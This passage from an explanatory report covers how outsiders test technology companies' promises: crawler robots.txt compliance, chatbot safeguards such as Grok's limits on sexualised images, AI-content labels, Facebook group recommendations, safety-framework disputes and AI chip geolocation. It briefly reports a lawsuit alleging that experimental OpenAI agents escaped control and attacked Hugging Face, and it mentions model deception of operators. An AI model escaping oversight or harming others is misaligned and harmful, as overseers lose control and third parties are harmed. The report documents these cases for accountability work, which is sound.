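Larger studies use the logs of real websites. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, examined about 3.9 million requests to 36 university websites, including visits from 130 crawlers that declared their names. On one busy site, they changed robots.txt every two weeks. After a baseline period, they asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to read only one directory, and finally to read nothing. (They exempted eight search-related crawlers from the last two rules.)

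| Crawler | Promised to obey? | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one directory | Read no pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
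| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. This is true on average, but four of these seven crawlers obeyed the total ban perfectly. OpenAI's crawlers did worse with the more complicated one-directory rule. They may have misread it, as *FP-Agent* says AI crawlers sometimes do.

Apple most clearly broke its promise, because its crawler mostly ignored the total ban and hardly changed its behaviour from the baseline period. Some of its visits might have been based on an old copy of the rules, since crawlers do not always reread the rules file when it changes. During the total ban, 15 of 47 crawlers never opened the file.

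The crawl-delay rule, which tells crawlers how long to wait between pages, is a poor test of whether they obey robots.txt. It is not part of the official robots.txt standard, and many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rule was in place.

The scores for the total ban also need care. They come from this formula:

compliance = requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests

A crawler that reads robots.txt once and then takes five forbidden pages scores 17 percent, but if it reads the file 20 times and takes the same five pages, it scores 80 percent despite doing just as much harm. Only a score of 100 percent is simple to interpret, because it means the crawler took no pages.

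Known Agents' *What is PerplexityBot?* reports a newer and much higher compliance rate for PerplexityBot, 98.7 percent as of 31 October 2026, based on visits to thousands of websites. Perplexity may have improved, but the two studies used different sites and methods. The newer figure also covers only visits made under the PerplexityBot name, so undeclared visits by Perplexity would not affect it.

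### Impostors

A server log can also implicate the wrong company. Any program can call itself Googlebot, and some have a reason to, because many sites give Google's crawler more access than other crawlers. If such a program ignores robots.txt, the violation appears in the log under Google's name.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which networks each crawler used. If at least 90 percent of a crawler's visits came from one network, they treated its visits from other networks as suspicious. They found suspicious visits for 18 crawlers, but only a handful for most of them. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103, and the crawler for Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had 381 out of 15,132, or 2.5 percent. Impostors this rare cannot explain Applebot's score. Impostors may be more common elsewhere, because the university filtered out some suspicious visitors before they reached the sites.

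The method also produces false alarms. The network it flags as suspicious for the marketing company Ahrefs carries Ahrefs's own name, and one of the networks it flags for Microsoft's Bing belongs to Microsoft. Published address lists and signatures would be a better check where companies provide them.

### Storage, training and deletion

Traffic shows that a company collected or transferred data, but not what the company did with it afterwards. A prompt that the company deletes after a second looks the same in a capture as one that it keeps for years or uses to train its next model.

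A product's later answers can sometimes show that it kept information from earlier. Vekaria and colleagues gave the browser assistants facts about an invented user, such as a home in Beverly Hills, and then asked related questions in a new tab. Four assistants gave answers that fitted the profile. But two of them, Monica and Sider, also answered "yes" to some of the questions when the researchers had given them no facts, so those answers alone are weak evidence of memory.

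An extension called Copilot: AI Assistant passed this comparison, since it answered "yes" only after receiving the information. But the extension kept the user's entire chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question. That could explain the change in its answers, so the result doesn't prove that the developer stored the facts on a server.

Seiden and colleagues found clearer evidence of storage. They took ten of their websites offline and questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were among those still repeating details from the missing pages, so either their developers or a search engine must have kept copies. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content both from the offline sites and from sites that had added a robots.txt ban.

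The second result doesn't show that anyone broke the ban. The crawlers had collected the pages before the ban, and robots.txt does not require a company to erase old copies. A returning visitor also received the same details each time, so the answers could not show when the visit took place. Changing the details every week would have helped separate old copies from new visits.

Testing a promise not to train on data is harder still. Someone could put invented details on a website or in a private chat, wait for a new model, and ask it about them with web search and memory switched off. If the model repeated several of the details, that would be strong evidence of training. Failure to repeat them would show very little, since models cannot recite most of the text they were trained on. Seiden and colleagues suggest using their method over a longer period to detect training, but their study probably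 detected only pages that chatbots looked up while answering.

Outsiders can measure even less when the claim is that data has been deleted. The South Korean commission recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, and IAPP reports that the company also had to undergo follow-up audits. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. An auditor with access to the servers could search them for the prompts, but the app's traffic would be the same whether or not Volcano Engine had erased them.

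## Test accounts and volunteer panels: checking promised safeguards, labels and limits

A decoy website tests a crawler by creating a situation in which it ought to stop. Outsiders can test many other promises in the same way. If a company says its chatbot refuses a certain kind of request, anyone with an account can make such requests and count the refusals. If a social network says it labels AI-generated pictures, anyone can post some and look for the labels.

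### Turning a promise into a test

Announcements are often vague about what a safeguard covers, so much of the work comes before the first request:

1. Fix the claim. The tester saves a dated copy of the announcement and notes which products, users and countries it covers.
2. Write the requests. Most should clearly fall under the promise, but some should be harmless, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests.
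3. Set the scoring rule. The tester decides in advance what counts as a failure and how to treat error messages and half-answers.
4. Repeat the requests. A chatbot's replies vary, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time.
5. Retest after the company announces a fix. The new round should include fresh wording, since the company may have blocked only the original requests.

One confirmed failure disproves a promise that something will never happen. If the promise is only to reduce it, the tester has to measure how often it happens and compare that with the rate before the change.

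### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester sends 100 forbidden requests and the chatbot refuses them all. The safeguard may be perfect, or it may fail too rarely for the tester to have noticed. If it fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least one time in 20. The bound is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

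| Requests with no failures | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A hundred refusals in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent. A service that receives 10,000 such requests a day could still be giving 300 forbidden answers. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

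The rule assumes that the requests are independent and resemble those of real users. Sending one prompt 100 times shows little about other prompts. People trying to get round a safeguard look for wording it misses, so they may succeed far more often than the tester did.

### Grok's limits on sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of many of them without their consent. On 14 January 2026, X announced technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from altering photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, according to the German broadcaster DW. The restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers. X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal, but did not say which places.

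Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told it that the people pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

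In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the system or from chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. xAI repeatedly replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies" and did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

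Grok produced no sexualised image in 24 cases, but not all of these are evidence that the safeguard worked. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error message or drew a different person. A fault could explain some of these outcomes just as well as a safeguard could.

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. This comparison shows that refusing such requests was technically possible, but not that the rivals never fail. If each received 43 requests, for example, its failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

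X's statement concerned the Grok account, which posts images publicly on X, and Reuters found that this account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The reporters' results therefore do not clearly contradict the statement. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* attributes to Elon Musk the broader claim that Grok had stopped making sexualised images of people without their consent, and the results do contradict that claim.

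Engadget also describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who used photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothing from the photographs in the app, on its website and in the chatbot interface on X, and the website did not require an account. The test is good evidence that the limits did not cover every route to Grok, but weaker evidence about consent, because the reporter was requesting edits to his own pictures.

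X's promise to block images where they are illegal is harder to test, because X did not say which places it meant. Separate results for the British and American reporters might at least have shown whether Grok treated the two countries differently.

The non-profit group AI Forensics reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53 percent of 20,000 images Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 percent.

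The fall was large, but most of it came before X's announcement. It also followed a decision on 9 January to limit image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users generated only 22 percent of the images before that decision and virtually all of them afterwards, and they may have asked for different pictures than unverified users had. Reuters avoided this problem by controlling the requests, though its 98 requests are little evidence of what most users were doing.

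IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a different failure, in which explicit images were still on Grok's platform in June. Images can stay online long after a company stops a chatbot from making new ones, so a tester would need to know when these were made before treating them as evidence that the January limits had failed.

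### Regulators with test accounts

Regulators can run the same tests and also demand internal records. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator keeps updating, says its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts to examine X and Grok that February and March.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported in October that accounts not verified as belonging to adults had still been able to access some pornographic material behind X's age checks, though only under specific conditions. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X changed the system immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without making a finding, and continued to investigate X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had used its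 legal powers to obtain information, so it may have learned of the fault from company records rather than test accounts.

Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes a planned study of chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, using accounts created for invented teenagers and invented adults. Comparing the two kinds of account can isolate the effect of an age safeguard. If a chatbot repeatedly refuses a request from the teenager but answers the adult, the stated age is probably the reason. The comparison would not show whether the service can recognise a teenager who claims to be an adult.

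### Labels on AI-generated pictures and videos

Many technology companies have promised to label AI-generated media using Content Credentials, a standard for recording how a file was made. An image generator adds signed metadata naming the tool, and a social network reads the metadata and shows a label. The system can fail if the generator adds no metadata, the network removes it during upload, or the network reads it but displays nothing. A tester can find which step failed by checking the file's metadata before posting it and again after downloading it.

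The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes uploading a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The original file contained Content Credentials, but every platform removed them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to find out.

A test of one video cannot give a platform's failure rate, and not all seven missing labels broke a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI-generated video. Meta, which owns two of the platforms, and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard, and X had left the group behind it. The test most clearly contradicts TikTok, which had also said that it would attach Content Credentials that stayed on its content after download (TikTok, 2024). TikTok had warned that automatic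 labelling might increase gradually, but the Post ran its test 17 months later.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, or 33 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was still a work in progress.

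Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved:

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These percentages depend on which tools the auditor used. The press-standards body IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, whereas Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to media from its meta.ai service. A platform that labelled everything from two companies and nothing from the third would score 67 percent if the auditor posted equal amounts from each. Part of a platform's low score can therefore result from a generator not adding credentials. That is a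 weaker defence for Instagram, because Meta owns both Instagram and meta.ai.

A fuller audit would also post genuine photographs, because a platform that put an AI label on every picture would score 100 percent on a test that used only AI-generated pictures, even though its labels would be useless.

Company totals are not enough to check whether promises about labels are kept. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content over 29 days in October 2024. This figure shows that Meta was labelling on a huge scale, but not how much AI-generated content it missed.

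Invisible watermarks are harder for outsiders to check, because without a detector a customer cannot tell a missing watermark from a working one. OpenAI said publicly that it embeds hidden markers in Sora videos and can detect them "with high accuracy", but the Post found that the detector was for internal use only. The version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

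Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry visible labels as well as hidden ones in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires such content to carry marks that machines can detect. Indicator ran both of its labelling audits before the EU requirement applied, so they measure how well companies kept voluntary promises. Testing compliance with the law would mean repeating the audits and scoring the company that makes the file separately from the platform that shows it.

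### Facebook's promise about political groups

A new test account has no friends or history, so it may get very different recommendations from those ordinary people get. A volunteer panel avoids this problem by collecting what a service shows to real users. The American news organisation The Markup built one, called Citizen Browser, to study Facebook.

The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes how a survey company invited a nationally representative sample of American adults to join a paid panel. Participants needed a desktop or laptop computer, Chrome and an active Facebook account, and had to install an app. About 95 percent of those invited did not complete registration, many because they did not trust the app or worried about privacy.

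The app opened Facebook one to three times a day and recorded the home page and suggested groups and pages. Software removed names, comments and personal photographs before anyone at The Markup saw the data, and it deleted the raw files after a month. An outside security company reviewed the system.

In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, and the company repeated this twice in early January 2021. The Markup (2021) checked data from more than 1,900 panellists and found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended to them most often in December 2020 were political. For Trump voters on the panel, the share was about a quarter. Facebook said it had a clear policy against such recommendations and was investigating.

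Trump voters were underrepresented on the panel, making up 28 percent of its members compared with 47 percent of American voters. They saw more political groups, so the panel probably understated the national figure. But the promise was to stop the recommendations altogether, so evidence from even an unrepresentative panel could refute it.

After Zuckerberg promised on 27 January to make the ban permanent, The Markup tested it again. *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) found that only one of the top 100 groups between February and June was political, but nearly a third of the 2,315 panellists had received at least one recommendation for a political group.

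Facebook had not said how it defined a political group, so The Markup searched group names for the main parties and for politicians such as the president and serving members of Congress. Reporters then removed false matches, such as groups about the musician Al Green, who shares his name with a congressman. This narrow rule missed many political groups, but it was hard to dispute that the groups it found were political.

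Facebook replied that even if every flagged group was a mistake, they made up only 0.2 percent of the groups it had recommended to the panel. This sounds very different from "nearly a third", but both can be true. Facebook recommended more than 460,000 groups during the test. If that total counts each group once for every person who saw it, the average panellist saw about 199:

460,000 ÷ 2,315 = about 199

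If 0.2 percent of recommendations are political and they fall at random, the chance that a panellist sees at least one is:

1 − 0.998^199 = about 0.33

Facebook's figure shows that political recommendations had become rare, and The Markup's shows that they still reached many people, so neither figure supports a claim that they had stopped.

Internal documents later confirmed the January finding. The Markup (2021) obtained them after the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave them to Congress, and reported that Facebook began investigating on the day the first article appeared. Facebook's systems sometimes took 24 to 48 hours to apply an updated list of political groups. Facebook also judged groups by their last seven days of content, so a group that stopped discussing politics for a week could come off the list. This turnover caused almost 90 percent of the political recommendation views that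 Facebook counted.

The panel could show that the promise had been broken but could not identify these causes. Panels also depend on the platform tolerating them. Facebook had already demanded that New York University end a similar project on political advertising.

### Promises that leave only documents

Observers can test almost nothing about some commitments by using an account. If a company promises to assess a model's risks before release, for example, the main evidence available to outsiders is a published report. Observers can save dated copies, compare versions, and check whether each report appears on time and covers what the company promised. These checks can reveal missing reports and contradictions, but not a false statement that the company repeats consistently.

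The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X has published three annual reports, and none mentions Grok as a potential risk. Anyone can check this by searching the reports.

Whether it broke the law is less clear. Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system. AI Forensics thinks the Act does not cover Grok's separate website and mobile apps, but agrees that X must assess the version built into its platform. The European Commission's investigation could settle the point, but was still open in early December 2026.

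California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published safety commitment can be illegal. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its preparedness framework, which links levels of risk to required safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

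Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release had violated SB 53. It argued that a "high" rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

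The documents establish the rating but do not settle the dispute. Outsiders can compare the two readings with the framework's text, and a paying customer could measure how long the model works without help. If it can work alone for long periods, even OpenAI's reading would require the safeguards. But a customer could not see safeguards that OpenAI used only internally.

Some of the model's other safeguards are easier to test. OpenAI says in its safety document that users can choose which websites the agent may visit. A customer could block a website they own, give the agent a task that would normally take it there, and check the site's server log for a visit.

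In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models, which customers could not test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack to it days later. If that is right, outsiders could not have learned of the problem from OpenAI's published assurances, because the company did not know about it either.

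## Locating chips and finding undeclared data centres

Some claims are about hardware, which outsiders cannot check through a user account. For example, a buyer might tell a chip seller that its chips will stay in Malaysia, or a government might list its data centres and say there are no others. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers keep getting them in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025.

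Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum, but researchers must assume what share of smuggling stays hidden. If half does, the total is twice the known amount, and if nine-tenths does, it is ten times that amount. Checking where individual chips are would replace some of this guesswork.

### Measuring distance by delay

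Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message and receives the reply t milliseconds later, the signal has made a round trip in that time, so the device that replied can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = 100 × t kilometres

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and an export-control agency suspects that it is in Shenzhen, in southern China. The agency sends messages to the chip from three landmark servers, whose locations it knows:

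| Landmark server | Time until reply | The chip is within | Fastest possible reply from Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 200 km | 26 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 7 ms | 700 km | 25 ms |
| Hong Kong | 40 ms | 4,000 km | 0.3 ms |

The chip must lie inside all three circles. The Singapore circle fits entirely inside the other two, so neither of them narrows the location further. The chip is within 200 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen. The Kuala Lumpur reply alone would also rule out Shenzhen. The Hong Kong reply cannot distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, since both are within 4,000 kilometres of Hong Kong.

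A direct fibre from Hong Kong to Johor would allow a reply in about 26 milliseconds, but this one took 40. Cables that follow coastlines, queues at routers, and the time the chip needs to prepare its answer all add delay. An operator can add more, so a chip in Shenzhen could wait 40 milliseconds before answering Hong Kong and seem as distant as one in Johor, but it could not answer Singapore in 2 milliseconds. A short delay therefore proves that a device is near, while a long one shows only that something slowed the reply, and an agency should treat it as a reason to investigate.

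The formula is based on signal speed in fibre. Microwave links carry signals about 50 percent faster, so a strict auditor would multiply the delay by 150 instead of 100. The Singapore circle would grow to 300 kilometres, which still excludes all of China.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip signal time, so even a small delay makes the result less precise. The method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, but export rules usually depend on which country a chip is in. It is least useful near borders and far from landmark servers.

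*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges signal delay harder to fake than satellite navigation, though satellite navigation would be more precise. A navigation receiver reports its own position, and its owner may be able to feed it false signals. With signal delay, the owner cannot make a signal arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

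### Why the chip has to identify itself

The timing shows only that some device near Singapore replied. An operator could leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer messages and send the AI chip elsewhere. To prevent this, the landmark server includes a new random number in each message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. The server can check the signature without knowing the key. The computer in Johor would have to forward the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which adds at least 26 milliseconds.

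The test therefore depends on protecting the chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue, because someone who extracted the key could answer as that chip from anywhere. A passing result would then be no evidence of the chip's location, and the timing would not reveal the problem.

CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal delay met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in an interview that CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially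 for following up suspicious results.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that monitors data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency.

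The operator installs a program on its servers. Newer chips sign a description of their own software with a built-in certificate, and a service run by Nvidia checks the result daily or on demand, according to Nvidia's technical description. This shows that a genuine chip with unaltered software replied, but not where it was. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to determine location. These delays are stronger evidence when an independent landmark server measures them, because a machine under the operator's control could report false delays.

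The signed check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to operators that refuse.

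Smugglers are unlikely to install the program, so the most useful signal may be that a chip Nvidia has sold never reports. Finding such chips requires a list of every chip and its buyer, and IAPS recommends a central registry for this reason. But a chip that doesn't report may also be faulty or still in its box. If many chips are in that state, inspectors will spend much of their time on honest customers.

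Nvidia acted while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three methods, which are on-site audits, certification by American companies that keep control of the chips, and signal delays measured from a trusted landmark server, and lets the department choose others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

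Supporters hoped to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text was still under negotiation in early December 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version allows a year before the requirement takes effect and describes inspections only as "periodic". Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the second point is a good one, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice for this reason. The department could still require surprise visits, since "periodic" does not rule them out.

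In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes his account more plausible, though software that willing customers install is easier to provide than a check that works against smugglers.

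China objects to the possibility of tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for location features. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports Nvidia's statement that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". That statement is compatible with Fleet Intelligence, which is software that operators install themselves. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it sends. But customers can't inspect the chip's circuits in the same way, so publishing the code addresses only part of China's objection.

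Critics also argue that location is the wrong thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on renting computing power remotely, and checking compliance with them requires identifying the customer, which measuring signal delay cannot do.

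### Tracing shipments and taking chips apart

Records can reveal diverted chips that will never respond to a location check. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government documents, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered suspicious, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers cannot show where the chips go after someone unpacks them.

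The best evidence of who made a chip is inside it. An analyst buys a sample, removes the packaging with chemicals and photographs the silicon, whose layout and markings may match a known product. The analyst then cuts through the chip and measures its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. These dimensions are characteristic of each manufacturer's production process and are much harder to disguise than a label.

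TechInsights, a Canadian firm that specialises in taking chips apart to analyse them, has examined several of Huawei's processors. In 2023 it found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the main chip in a new Huawei phone using a 7-nanometre process. This finding supported the claim that China could make fairly advanced chips despite American restrictions.

Huawei's AI chips were evidence against a broader version of that claim. In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's leading AI processor at the time, and found silicon made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the United States tightened its rules in 2020, and TSMC said it had stopped supplying Huawei that year. The teardown does not directly contradict either statement, because it shows who made the silicon but not who ordered it. TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese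 company, Sophgo, after finding that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

In 2025 TechInsights found TSMC silicon again in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC said the silicon appeared to date from before the 2024 discovery. If so, Huawei was using up a stockpile, and anyone who used its AI chip sales to estimate China's own production would have overestimated it.

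Samples limit how far the finding extends. If five randomly chosen processors all contain foreign silicon, the share made in China could still be as high as 45 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

Analysts take whatever chips they can buy, so they rarely get a random sample. A single foreign-made chip is enough to refute a claim that every chip is domestic, but estimating the domestic share would take samples from different months and buyers.

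### What states could check about each other

Export controls concern chips that one country sells to another, but an agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover each country's own chips and data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking that a state uses its declared computing as it says and checking that it has no undeclared computing. The second is harder because an inspector has no address to visit.

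Some kinds of evidence are available without the other state's consent:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Whether the heat comes from AI chips |
| Energy data | The size of an electrical load, and so a limit on computing | What the load is, and violations too small to stand out |
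| Customs and financial records | Purchases of chips beyond what declared sites need | Chips made at home or acquired earlier |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Potentially anything, including what a model is for | Whether other countries should believe the source |

Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement to its main methods. The second view fits the evidence from Memphis better. Thermal cameras were useful there because people already knew about the site and could fly over it. Heat seen from a satellite shows that a building is using energy, but steelworks and chemical plants also give off heat.

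Wasil and colleagues compare energy monitoring to how economists check China's growth figures against its electricity use. Such comparisons are good at exposing large discrepancies, but much worse at finding an extra 10 megawatts in a country that uses hundreds of thousands.

Customs records may be more useful than searches for buildings because AI chips come from very few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and developers can increasingly split one training run across many small sites, so a search for large ones could miss them all. Tracking requires cooperation from chip-making countries and will miss chips that nobody recorded before it began.

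Checking declared sites requires access. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. To learn what the chips are doing, they could use "compute accounting", which works like an audit of a company's spending. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s:

Computing available in 30 days: 10,000 × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

Work that the operator declares and inspectors confirm: 7.0 million chip-hours

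Unexplained: 0.2 million chip-hours

Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so such a run needs about 7 million chip-hours. The unexplained hours would cover less than 3 percent of that, but 35 such sites, each with the same number of unexplained hours, could together supply enough for one run a month. An agreement would therefore need to set limits for the whole country.

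The difficult step is confirming the declared work. Inspectors could rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trust, or compare the declarations with readings from power meters and devices that copy the traffic between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states could probably get round such devices until researchers have developed them much further. Staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers could begin sooner because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work.

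A simpler restriction would limit the connections between chips. Training across many machines requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires sending out only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group but very slow links to the outside. Inspectors would have to visit and monitor the equipment but would not need to read anyone's code. The paper describes the method as especially promising, though better techniques for training over slow connections would weaken it.

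### What nuclear monitoring suggests

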